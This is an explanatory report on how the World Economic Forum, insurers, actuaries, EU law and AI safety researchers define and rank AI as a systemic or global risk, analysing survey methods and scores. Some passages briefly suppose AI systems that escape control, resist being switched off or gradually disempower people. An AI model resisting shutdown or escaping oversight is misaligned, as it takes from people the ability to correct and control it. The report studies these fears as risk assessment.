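# How global risk reports, insurers and AI safety researchers assess AI as a systemic risk

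## What counts as a systemic or global risk, and who assesses it

Every year insurers, governments, international bodies and research groups publish assessments of dangers that could damage the world economy or a large part of society. These assessments have covered war, disease, financial crises and extreme weather for decades, and they now also cover artificial intelligence (AI). Some authors consider a faulty AI model that causes losses at thousands of companies on the same day. Others consider terrorists who use AI to design a weapon, or AI systems that people can no longer control. Authors often use the same terms in different ways. For example, a central banker means something different by "systemic risk" than a lawyer who applies the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

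### Global risk and systemic risk

The broadest term is "global risk". The *Global Risks Report 2026* from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, defines it as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant share of world GDP, population or natural resources. The definition depends on the size of the harm, not on whether it spreads from one place to another, so a huge volcanic eruption can qualify as well as a banking collapse. The Forum separates risks from "structural forces", which are long-term shifts such as climate change that can alter the speed, spread and scope of risks without being risks themselves. It lists harmful outcomes of AI among its 33 global risks and counts "technological acceleration", which includes the growth in computing power behind AI, as a structural force.

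The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. After the crisis that began in August 2007, the G20 governments asked for guidance on which banks and markets could endanger the rest. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It calls a risk systemic if damage within the financial system could interrupt the services that banks and markets provide, badly enough to seriously harm the "real economy" of production, jobs and trade. A fall in share prices that makes households poorer counts only if it also disrupts financial services, for example by weakening banks so much that they lend less.

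The definition is based on the idea that a bank manages its own risks and returns but has little reason to weigh the damage its failure would do to everyone else. To judge the potential damage, the three bodies proposed looking at a firm's size, whether others could take over its services (substitutability), and its links to other firms (interconnectedness). They added that small institutions can matter as a group if they get into trouble together, and that more institutions become systemic in a panic, when one failure makes people doubt the soundness of others.

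When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, they had about $231 billion in deposits above the US deposit insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, officials feared that uninsured depositors elsewhere would rush to withdraw their money and set off a wider crisis. They invoked the systemic risk exception, a legal provision that let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the public deposit insurer, protect every depositor instead of choosing the cheapest way to wind the banks up. The estimated cost was $16.7 billion, which the insurer set out to recover from 110 other banks.

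Whether the danger was real is still debatable. According to the same briefing, two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation, and other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own. The guarantee may have prevented a broader run, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The same problem arises wherever people assess systemic risk, because the harm comes from failures spreading, which authorities try to prevent.

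### Why many firms depend on a few AI models

Outside finance, "systemic risk" refers more broadly to the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and impairs the whole. People apply the term to AI partly because of how companies obtain the technology.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its core is a model, a very large mathematical function that developers adjust, or "train", on huge collections of examples. An AI agent uses such a model for tasks with many steps. It may search the web, edit files, write and run programs, or place orders, often without a person approving each step. An agent's mistake can therefore do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if somebody acts on it.

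Training a leading model takes so much computing power, money and specialist labour that only a handful of companies can do it. Most other firms rent access to a model over the internet or buy software with one built in. A bank's customer-service tool, a hospital's note-taking program and a law firm's search engine may therefore all run on the same model, even though the three organisations have never dealt with one another. This reliance of many firms on the same few suppliers of AI models, cloud computing (rented data centres) or chips is usually called provider concentration.

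Concentration in the lower layers is easier to measure. Three companies controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). The figure appears in *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*, a German-language Reuters story on cash.ch. Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken*, on the same research by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics (LSE), adds that 88% of Taiwan's semiconductor plants are in areas of extreme earthquake risk.

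How dangerous this is depends on substitutability as well as market share. A company that can move its work to a rival model within an hour loses little from an outage. But having several suppliers is no protection if their models behave alike. Jón Daníelsson, who directs the LSE's Systemic Risk Centre, argues in the Moneycab article that institutions using similar models and reacting at machine speed could turn a manageable shock into a systemic one before anyone has time to respond. The researchers also counted 24% more links than in 2019 between the risks that 91 large US companies disclose. That is weaker evidence, because a company may describe a link more fully in its filings without the link having grown.

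### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

EU law now defines systemic risk in two ways. The rules behind the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, stay close to the 2009 wording. According to the Banque centrale du Luxembourg's *Main concepts*, they define it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy.

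The AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies from the model's developer to the final user. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

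The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. It calls those companies downstream providers. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is relative, so on a literal reading a model could meet it on release and fall below it two years later without having changed.

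*Article 51* of the Act sets out two ways a model can receive the systemic-risk label. Technical tests may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*). A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in the Commission's own decisions, according to its guidance on AI agents.

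Financial authorities define systemic risk by what could stop a system from working, whereas the AI Act defines it by the harm a class of models could cause. If an outdated, modest model were built into thousands of payroll programs and a hidden flaw corrupted them all in the same week, that would be a systemic failure in the general sense. It would probably not be a systemic risk under the Act, because the harm has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. Conversely, Sayssa counts loss of control over a model among the risks the Act covers, and that could happen while every bank and payment network kept working.

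Critics doubt that the term is precise enough for a law. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty about these models into the law, as a flexible yet uncertain legal category, instead of resolving it. The changing standard for high-impact capabilities supports this argument. However, the IMF, BIS and FSB made a respectable defence of vagueness in 2009, when they argued that overly specific criteria tempt firms to game them. The computing threshold is the most exact part of the EU test and so the most open to that objection, since developers know in advance where it is set. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models that stay below the threshold.

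### Accumulation, emerging risk and catastrophe

Insurers assess how the same dependence on shared technology could affect their own finances. Insurance works because policyholders mostly suffer losses at different times, so the premiums of the many pay the claims of the few. Accumulation, or aggregation, is the danger that many losses will instead come together. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (2021) describes it as the likelihood of a larger build-up of claims than the insurer expected, because many exposures are tied to the same event or to related events. In the paper's example, a successful attack on a cloud provider could interrupt the business of many clients at once and leave their insurer with correlated losses, meaning losses that occur together because they share a cause.

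Accumulation and systemic risk do not always occur together. An outage that costs uninsured companies billions adds nothing to any insurer's accumulation. A much smaller outage could cripple an insurer whose customers all use the affected supplier, yet barely affect the wider economy.

Insurers also use the term "emerging risk", which describes how much is known about a danger. Swiss Re's *SONAR* (2025), an annual report on such risks, covers new or changed risks that are hard to quantify and could have a major impact on society and industry. Once insurers have enough claims to price a risk, it can stop being emerging even if it hasn't become any smaller.

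AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing severe harm, mostly use two other terms. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but most catastrophes would not be existential. For example, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic, and a global risk in the Forum's sense, but it would not be existential because the survivors could rebuild.

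Existential risk differs from every risk an insurer or a bank supervisor handles because no one could recover if the event happened. A regulator can guarantee deposits after a bank fails, and an insurer can pay after a loss, but neither remedy would help after extinction. Safety researchers therefore concentrate on prevention and on tail risk, the rare outcomes far worse than the usual ones. This focus leaves them with no past cases of the event they fear most.

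### Who writes the assessments, and for what

Most of the evidence on AI as a large-scale risk is in six kinds of document. They are written for different readers and to inform different decisions, which explains much of their disagreement.

| Document | Who writes it | For whom | Horizon | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception survey | World Economic Forum and similar bodies | Business and political leaders | One, two and ten years in the Forum's survey | Which dangers deserve attention |
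| Emerging-risk report | Insurers and reinsurers | Their own staff, clients and other insurers | Short to medium term | Where to adjust strategy and policies |
| Loss scenario | Insurers, actuaries and modelling firms | Underwriters and risk managers | Often a single year | How much cover to sell, and at what price |
| Government risk register | Government departments | Emergency planners and the public | A few years | What to prepare for |
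| Financial-stability review | Central banks and financial supervisors | Regulators, finance ministries and markets | Current weaknesses and the near future | Whether to tighten supervision or rules |
| Safety analysis | Academics, non-profit groups and AI companies | Developers and lawmakers | From the next model release to several decades | Whether and how to build, release or regulate a model |

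For the 2026 edition of its report, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, universities, government, international organisations and civil society between 12 August and 22 September 2025, asking them to judge the severity of each risk. It also drew on interviews, workshops and a separate poll in which over 11,000 business leaders named the most severe threats to their own countries. A perception survey of this kind can show what well-placed people fear and how their fears change from year to year, but it cannot show how often the feared events happen.

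A company's own specialists choose the risks in an emerging-risk report. Swiss Re scans for early signals, checks the candidates internally and consults outside scientists, clients and other insurers. It then rates each risk's likely impact as high, medium or low. A risk from an earlier edition returns only if something significant has changed. For example, the 2023 edition had an article on the hacking of AI systems, so the lack of a similar article in a later year does not mean that Swiss Re thinks the danger has passed.

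Loss scenarios are the most numerical of the six. Each describes one event, such as a cloud outage, and estimates the resulting claims, and some add a yearly probability. The estimates are less certain than they look. In a 2019 exercise described by the American Academy of Actuaries, several modelling firms received the same list of 46 US companies and the same standard cyber policy, and their results varied significantly. AI adds a further difficulty because its failures may cause losses beyond those covered by cyber policies. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, proposes a framework for these wider losses.

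Governments assess a wider range of risks. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, for instance, places dangers from floods to terrorist attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. It rates a reasonable worst case for each so that planners know what to prepare for, and therefore gives little information about more severe cases.

Bodies that review financial stability can collect confidential data but cannot always act on what they find. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council must report every year, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services*, it generally cannot make rules itself and may only recommend action to its member regulators or to Congress. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) does a similar review for insurance. It gathers data from individual insurers, calculates systemic risk scores and chooses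 themes for closer study. One theme for 2026, according to its *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026), is how advances in AI affect insurers' ability to withstand cyberattacks.

AI safety researchers have no common format for their analyses. Some reason from theory about how an advanced system might escape control, some test existing models for dangerous abilities, and some ask experts to estimate the probability of disaster. European law now requires companies to assess and manage the risks of models that carry the systemic-risk label, including risks that arise when a model acts as an agent. A company that analyses its own model knows far more about it than any outsider, but also has a commercial interest in releasing it.

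## How the World Economic Forum's survey scores AI

The World Economic Forum published the 2026 edition of its annual report on 14 January 2026. Its rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, which the Forum has used for two decades to collect the views of people in its own network. AI came 8th among the risks that respondents thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. It came 30th of 33 for severity over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. These rankings differ partly because respondents believe AI will become more dangerous, and partly because of how the Forum asks its questions and counts the answers.

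### Who takes part and what the Forum asks

The World Economic Forum received 1,564 responses and used 1,302 of them. It removed apparent duplicates, responses completed in under two minutes, and responses that contained only personal details. Of the remaining respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and about 10% each from governments and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America, and 5.6% lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Every response counted equally in the global rankings.

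All respondents rated the same 33 risks: nine economic, eight societal, six environmental, six technological and four geopolitical. The entry for AI, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", covers intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This definition includes both a biased hiring tool and an AI system that nobody can shut down, so readers cannot tell from a rating which kind of harm the respondent had in mind. The other technological entries are misinformation and disinformation, cyber insecurity, online harms, censorship and surveillance, and the adverse outcomes of other frontier technologies such as quantum computing.

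The survey has several parts, and fewer people answered the later ones.

| Part | What respondents do | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| One-year risks | Choose the one risk most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026 | 1,302 |
| Severity | Rate each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), over two years and over ten | 1,105 |
| Consequences | Take ten randomly chosen risks and name up to five others that each would be likely to trigger | 934 |
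| Risk governance | Choose the most promising ways to reduce the risks they rated 6 or 7 over ten years | 738 |
| Outlook | Describe the outlook for the world on a five-step scale from "calm" to "stormy" | 928 |
| World politics | Choose which of four descriptions will best fit the global political environment in ten years | 926 |

The Forum counts anyone who answered at least one item in a part of the survey. The 1,105 therefore includes anyone who rated even one risk over one period, so the number who rated AI may be somewhat lower.

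Severity is meant to reflect a risk's global impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources. For the two-year and ten-year rankings, the Forum orders risks by the simple average of their severity ratings. For the one-year ranking, it counts how many people chose each risk.

### AI's place in three editions

About 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, chose AI as the most likely global crisis of 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures against rivals, came first with 18%, and armed conflict came second with 14%. The lower places are much closer together, with economic downturn 6th at 5% and inequality 10th at 3%, according to the World Economic Forum. Even in a true random sample of this size, chance could move a 4% share by about one percentage point either way, enough to place AI anywhere from 6th to 10th.

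| Edition | Fieldwork | Responses used | One-year rank | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Not comparable | Not comparable | Different question | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 2 September to 18 October 2024 | 909 | 13th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | 1,302 | 8th | 30th | 5th |

AI's one-year rank has changed most. AI was 13th in the World Economic Forum's list for 2025, with at most 2% of the votes, and entered the top ten a year later. The 2024 edition has no equivalent figure because it used a different question, which let respondents choose up to five risks from a separate list of 20. They now choose one from the full list of 33.

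AI's two-year and ten-year ranks have barely moved. The World Economic Forum (2024) already reported them at 29th and 6th two years earlier. In its chapter on the long-term outlook, *Global Risks 2034*, the Forum interpreted the higher ten-year rank as probably reflecting the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks. When AI's two-year rank slipped to 31st the following year, after many companies had begun using the technology, the *Global Risks Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) called the concern low and warned against complacency.

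In the 2022 edition, the ten-year top ten had one technological risk, "adverse tech advances", which is much broader than AI and ranked 8th, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). The top ten now has three: misinformation and disinformation (4th), AI (5th) and cyber insecurity (8th).

Respondents were nevertheless fairly hopeful about technology overall. In the 2026 survey, 32% expected a calm or stable technological outlook over two years and 18% over ten. The World Economic Forum describes technology as the relative outlier among its five categories in the ten-year results, because more respondents remained optimistic about it than about the other four. Respondents can therefore rate AI as a severe risk and still believe that technology will mostly do well.

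### How small differences become large gaps in rank

The World Economic Forum publishes the share of respondents who gave AI each rating. The table shows these shares in the order that best fits the published averages.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6% | 22% | 26% | 21% | 15% | 5% | 4% | 3.50 |
| Ten years | 2% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 22% | 23% | 28% | 5.28 |

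Each average can be rebuilt by multiplying each rating by its share, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the shares. For the two-year outlook, the results add up to 1×6 + 2×22 + 3×26 + 4×21 + 5×15 + 6×5 + 7×4 = 345 and the rounded shares to 99, so the average is 3.48. For the ten-year outlook, it is 530 divided by 101, or 5.25. The small differences from the published figures are consistent with rounding.

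Only 9% of respondents gave AI a 6 or 7 over two years, but about half did over ten years. The average score rose by 1.78 points, far more than chance could explain. Some increase was to be expected, since a longer period gives any danger more time to occur, and respondents expected nearly all the risks to worsen. Geoeconomic confrontation was the only one whose score fell.

Many scores lie close together, so the ranks exaggerate small differences. In the two-year ranking, disruptions to critical infrastructure came 22nd with a score of 3.69, 0.19 points above AI in 30th place. The two would have tied if about one in five respondents had rated AI one point higher and nothing else had changed. Societal polarization, in 3rd place with 4.65, scored 1.15 points above AI on the seven-point scale.

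Scores on the ten-year list are also clustered. Societal polarization came 9th with 5.12, 0.16 behind AI, while economic downturn (4.31) and frontier technologies (4.30) came 24th and 25th. With about 1,100 ratings, chance alone could move an average by roughly a tenth of a point, even in a random sample. AI's place near the top of the list is therefore fairly secure, but its exact rank and its one-place rise since the previous edition are not.

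The same caution applies to the Forum's statement that AI has the largest rise in rank of all 33 risks. AI climbed 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, but biodiversity loss climbed 24, from 26th to 2nd, and its severity score rose more than any other risk's.

### Business leaders' views of their own countries

The Forum's separate poll of business leaders, the Executive Opinion Survey, ran in 116 economies between March and June 2025. From a list of 34 risks, respondents chose the five most likely to pose the biggest threat to their country over the next two years.

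AI ranked much higher here than in the two-year list of global risks. According to the World Economic Forum, it came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, and second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia. It was among the top five in 20 economies, including the United States, where it came fourth. Its average ranking was highest in South-Eastern Asia, where it came fourth.

These results are consistent with AI's 30th place in the main survey. An executive can think that AI threatens German industry without expecting it to do severe damage to the world by 2028. Respondents here also choose only five risks and do not have to say how serious the other 29 are, so a risk that many people put fifth can rank well even if nobody regards it as a disaster.

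The national figures are less reliable than the total of 11,000 respondents suggests, because that is about 95 people per economy on average. The Forum also uses different partner organisations in different economies. It lists Dynata, a survey company, as its partner for 12 economies. AI was among the top five risks in five of these (Belgium, Germany, Indonesia, the Philippines and the United States), compared with 15 of the other 104. The gap may reflect real differences between the countries, but it may also reflect the kind of people each partner reached.

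### How the Forum expects harm from AI to spread

The part of the survey on consequences comes closest to measuring systemic risk in the general sense, because it covers how one danger leads to another. The Forum uses the answers to draw a network map, in which each point is a risk and lines join risks that at least 25% of respondents connected. The size of a point depends on how often respondents named the risk as a cause or a consequence.

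Since each person saw only ten of the 33 risks, at most about 280 people considered the consequences of AI. If the 25% threshold applies to those who saw a given risk, the only reading that makes practical sense, about 70 people were enough to put a link on the map. The map is based on a count of opinions about direct links and doesn't estimate how probable a link is, how strong the effect would be or how long it would take.

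The World Economic Forum's map for AI shows 13 risks connected to it. The most closely associated include cyber insecurity, and misinformation and disinformation. The others include unemployment, inequality, polarization, censorship and disruptions to critical infrastructure. Inequality is the most connected risk on the full map for the second year running.

A chapter called "AI at large" uses such links to build scenarios for the next ten years, and presents the most severe outcomes as worst cases. In the first, companies replace staff with AI faster than new kinds of job appear, partly because governments fear falling behind their rivals and do little to slow them down. Most of the gains go to owners of capital and highly skilled workers, while wages fall for people whose skills are no longer in demand. Households then spend less, tax revenue shrinks, and heavily indebted governments can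 offer little help. Inequality grows and politics becomes more polarized. The Forum expects a stronger reaction if managers and professionals lose their jobs, since they have more political influence and easier access to the media.

Each step is plausible, but the first is uncertain. The chapter cites an estimate that employers worldwide will create 170 million jobs by 2030 and eliminate 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. It also cites a much more pessimistic estimate that AI will remove up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The rest of the chain depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate. A net gain could still hurt many people if the new jobs were in other places or needed other skills, but it would put much less strain on public finances.

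In the second story, deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, recordings or videos) become so common that people can no longer tell what is genuine. A politician can then dismiss real evidence of a scandal as fake, and voters may believe in a scandal that never happened. Disputes about policy turn into disputes about basic facts, which makes it harder for society to deal with the job losses in the first story. The Forum thinks these effects could reinforce one another, as unemployment increases extremism, distrust helps false information spread and governments respond to unrest with more surveillance.

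In the third story, armed forces use AI to detect threats and to recommend or carry out responses. In the Forum's example, an automated early-warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack. Its response triggers an adversary's AI system, and war begins within seconds, before leaders on either side can talk. Competition makes such an accident more likely because each military fears that its rivals will deploy first, which gives it a reason to cut testing short. The survey offers little support for this part of the chapter. Armed conflict does not appear on the map of risks directly linked to AI, so fewer than a quarter of respondents can have named it as a direct consequence of AI.

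In the Forum's last story, AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over one function after another, and people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. AI safety researchers call this gradual disempowerment. The Forum calls losing control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies", but its story does not depend on a sudden takeover or exponential growth in capabilities. Companies that use AI to develop better AI may also stop understanding their own systems, which would leave regulators even further behind.

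All four stories are mainly about how people, governments and armies react to AI. The chapter has little on how one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. It also gives no probability for any of the stories, so it is more useful for deciding which links to investigate than how much to spend on each.

### Problems with the method

The severity question asks for the "likely impact" of each risk, and the Forum does not ask separately how probable the risk is. Suppose two respondents agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years and will otherwise do modest harm. One answers 7 with the catastrophe in mind, while the other discounts it as improbable and answers 3. Their average is 5, although they differ only in how they read the question. An average also doesn't show how many people fear the worst outcomes, which matters when comparing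 these scores with estimates of AI catastrophe.

Probability does enter the one-year question, where respondents choose the risk most likely to present a crisis, but each can name only one. Someone who chose tariffs may have thought an AI crisis almost as likely, or almost impossible. This also helps explain how AI can rank 8th for 2026 and 30th over the two years to 2028. A small group of very worried respondents can put a risk high in the first ranking, while the second depends on everyone's scores. The share who chose AI for 2026 was 4%, the same as the share who gave it a 7 over two years, though they may not be the same people.

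The categories also overlap. A respondent who worries about AI-generated propaganda could express it under AI, misinformation or both. The World Economic Forum accepts that AI's low two-year rank may mean either that respondents see AI risks as distant or that they see them as part of more current risks, such as misinformation or armed conflict. In the second case, respondents may be very worried about AI in the near term but have recorded their concern under other categories, such as misinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years, or cyber insecurity, which ranked 6th.

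Changes to the list suggest that a risk's rank depends heavily on how the categories are drawn. For the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum moved cybercrime into the category of crime and illicit economic activity, and that category rose 17 places in the two-year ranking, to 11th. In the next edition cybercrime was back under cyber insecurity, and the crime category fell to 23rd. Lack of economic opportunity rose 17 places in the year it absorbed unemployment, and concentration of strategic resources rose 12 when it absorbed the concentration of technological power. Other events may have contributed to each change, but the new definitions very likely played some part.

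The last of these changes directly affects AI. Dependence on a few suppliers of models or chips now fits best under an economic heading, concentration of strategic resources and technologies, which came 15th over two years and 11th over ten. The World Economic Forum also cites an estimate that worldwide spending on AI would reach $1.5 trillion in 2025 and $2 trillion in 2026, and warns that investors could turn against AI companies if they doubt the returns. That would fall under a separate heading, asset bubbles, which came 18th over two years. Adding these scores together would not show how worried respondents are about AI as a whole, because the same fear may have raised several of them.

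The survey is also limited because its respondents are people connected to the Forum who agreed to take part. The Forum does not claim that they represent the world's experts, let alone its population. The margins of error given above are therefore only a minimum, because they account for chance in a random sample but not for the absence of people outside the network. The number of responses also grew by 43% between the last two surveys, so a small change in rank may reflect new respondents rather than changed opinions.

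Few people can know much about all 33 risks. The survey gives a water supply specialist's rating of AI the same weight as that of a researcher who tests AI models, and the published profile of respondents covers their organisation, region, age and gender, but not their field. Equal weighting is reasonable if the aim is to learn what influential people in general worry about. If the aim is to learn how dangerous AI is, it would be better to give more weight to people who study it, although they may overrate the importance of their subject.

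The World Economic Forum doesn't present the rankings as forecasts. Saadia Zahidi, one of its managing directors, writes in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions" but describes a range of possible futures to help prevent and manage risks.

Past two-year rankings support her caution. Inflation came 7th in the 2024 edition, 29th in 2025 and 21st in 2026, even though successive editions cover periods that overlap by about a year. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from 9th to 1st in one year, which the Forum links to a year of uncertainty over trade policy. Respondents seem to react strongly to recent news. If AI rises in the list after a widely reported accident, that will show that people noticed the accident but will be weak evidence that the underlying danger has grown.

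## Rankings by insurers, actuaries and the United Nations

Insurers, brokers and professional bodies also run risk surveys, and AI ranks higher in most of them than in the World Economic Forum's. In January 2026, AI came second in a survey of business risks by the German insurer Allianz. In October, the French insurer AXA announced that its experts considered AI the greatest emerging risk, ahead of climate change. The results depend heavily on who answered, which risks they could choose from and whose losses they had in mind.

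### Harm to society and harm to the firm

AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) covers dangers to society as a whole. The polling company Ipsos questioned 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries between 14 May and 24 June 2026. *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), an article in the French magazine L'ADN, reports that each respondent picked five risks from a list of 20 and ranked them by potential impact over the next five to ten years. The category "AI and big data" rose from 4th to 1st among the experts and from 7th to 2nd among the public, who still ranked climate change first. Among the experts, climate change had lost first place only once before, to pandemics in 2020.

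The previous edition, AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), gave a risk five points for each first place, four for each second place and so on down to one. This favours a risk that many people worry about a little. Suppose that 20 out of 100 respondents put climate change first and the others leave it out, while 60 put AI fourth. Climate change gets 100 points and AI gets 120, although nobody ranks AI first. In 2026, climate change led the ranking in every age group of the public, but L'ADN reports that only 18% of people aged 65 and over, and 13% of those under 45, put it first.

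For its yearly Risk Barometer, which covers risks to business, Allianz (2026) surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025. They included corporate customers, brokers, trade organisations and Allianz's own underwriters and claims experts. Each chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks they considered most important for it. IT-Online's *Cyber still the top business risk as AI closes the gap* (2026) reports that cyber incidents came first with 42% and AI second with 32%. The ten-point gap is the largest lead cyber incidents have ever had.

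AI's earlier ranks in the Allianz survey were 11th in 2021, 12th in 2022, 14th in 2023, 12th in 2024 and 10th in 2025. AXA's experts became worried much sooner, moving AI from 14th to 4th in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to L'ADN. One likely reason is that people can worry about AI's effects on society as soon as they read about it, whereas it can damage a company only once the company, its suppliers or its rivals use it. Allianz cautions that its categories have changed, so the early ranks may not describe quite the same risk.

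Although AI ranked high among the risks in Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026), close to half of the respondents thought it was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and a fifth thought the opposite.

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, answered a narrower question about their own employers. In January 2026, the Casualty Actuarial Society and the research institute of the Society of Actuaries collected more than 350 survey responses. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports separately on just over 100 chief risk officers, chief actuaries and other senior people who were personally invited. Each chose, from a list of 17 risks, the one likely to have the greatest impact on their organisation in 2026 and the one likely to have the greatest impact three or more years ahead.

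Only 8% of this senior group chose AI for 2026, level with cyber events and behind financial volatility (25%), geoeconomic shifts such as tariffs (19%) and extreme weather (14%). For the later period, AI came first with 27%, ten points ahead of financial volatility. The actuaries' definition of the AI risk is almost word for word the World Economic Forum's, so the definition cannot explain why AI came first here and 5th in the Forum's ten-year list. The difference more likely comes from the survey's focus on respondents' own organisations, their profession and the counting of first choices instead of average scores. In both surveys, respondents worried far more about AI in the later period than in the near term.

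Bean and Hall also asked which two risks would do the most damage together or in sequence. AI appeared in 33% of the pairs that senior respondents named first, most often with cyber events or with financial volatility (9% each). With 136 possible pairs and so few respondents, this much agreement is unlikely to be chance. But respondents did not have to explain the connection, so someone who paired AI with financial volatility may have been thinking of a crash in AI shares or of faulty models at many banks.

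The accounting firm PwC and the Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation found a similar result in *Insurance Banana Skins*, their biennial survey of hundreds of insurance professionals. Respondents named cyber-crime, AI and technological change as the most urgent threats over the next two to three years, according to PwC's *Technology Related Risks to Insurance Industry Reach Historic Highs* (2025).

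Aon, an insurance broker, surveys risk managers about threats to their own organisations, so its list is closest in design to Allianz's. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* covers dangers to the world, as the Forum's does, but its respondents also judge how well prepared international institutions are.

### What the respondents fear from AI

AXA asks people who have chosen a risk what worries them most about it. For AI in 2026, 34% of both experts and the public named human rights, bias and the misuse of data, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026). Jobs came second, named by 28% of experts and 30% of the public, and the "black box" effect, the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reached a decision, came third. Among people under 35, jobs came first, according to L'ADN. Ordinary AI products can already cause all three kinds of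 harm without escaping human control.

The most common answer in 2025 was "Emergence of advanced AI threatening human interests and violating human rights policies", which 43% of experts and 50% of the public chose. The first half of this option resembles what safety researchers call loss of control, but the second half covers much more familiar problems. Someone worried about either an AI system that resists being switched off or police use of facial recognition could choose it. AXA's commentary shortens the option to AI "threatening human interests or rights", which is broader still. The 43% therefore doesn't show how many experts feared advanced AI as such.

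| Main concern about AI | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI threatening human interests and violating human rights policies | 43% | Not in the top three |
| Human rights, bias and misuse of data | Not in the top three | 34% |
| Effects on jobs | About 6% at most | 28% |
| Black box effect | 24% | Third |
| Lack of uniform regulation | 23% | Not in the top three |

The 2026 answers group human rights with bias and data misuse instead of with advanced AI. If AXA still offered the "advanced AI" option, fewer people chose it than the black box effect. The share for jobs also suggests that the options changed. In 2025, the three leading answers and a fourth, about unequal investment between regions, took 94% of the experts' choices, leaving at most about 6% for jobs. A change in opinion could have raised that share to 28% in a year, but a new or reworded option is a simpler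 explanation, especially since the 2025 list of risks had a separate entry for the future of work.

The two editions therefore do not show that fear of advanced AI collapsed. AXA asked about the subject more directly in 2023, a few weeks after researchers and technology executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful models. According to L'ADN, 64% of the experts and 70% of the public thought it necessary to halt AI research. Those answers are better evidence of alarm about where the technology is heading, although news coverage of the letter may have influenced them.

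According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), only 9% of the experts who put AI among their top risks thought public authorities were well prepared for AI risks, and only 3% of those in Europe did. Infobae gives the 9% as a share of all the experts, but the report is clear that it covers only this group. Confidence across the whole panel may be higher, since experts who think governments have AI under control are presumably less likely to choose it as a top risk.

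The figure has stayed low for years, at 7% in 2023 and 11% in 2025. L'ADN observes that neither the EU's AI Act nor three years of public debate has changed it. But the question measures confidence rather than whether the law works, and many of the Act's effects would be invisible to an insurance employee. The public is more trusting, especially younger people. In 2026, 37% of those under 35 thought the authorities were prepared, compared with 21% of those aged 55 and over. The experts' preferred remedies were stronger regulation (40%) and better frameworks for governing risk (36%), according to Infobae.

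### How much of AXA's jump is real

AXA changed both its expert panel and its list of risks in 2026, so L'ADN advises caution in interpreting the changes in rank. The list shrank from 25 risks to 20 even though AXA added social fragmentation, so at least six of the old entries must have been dropped or merged with others.

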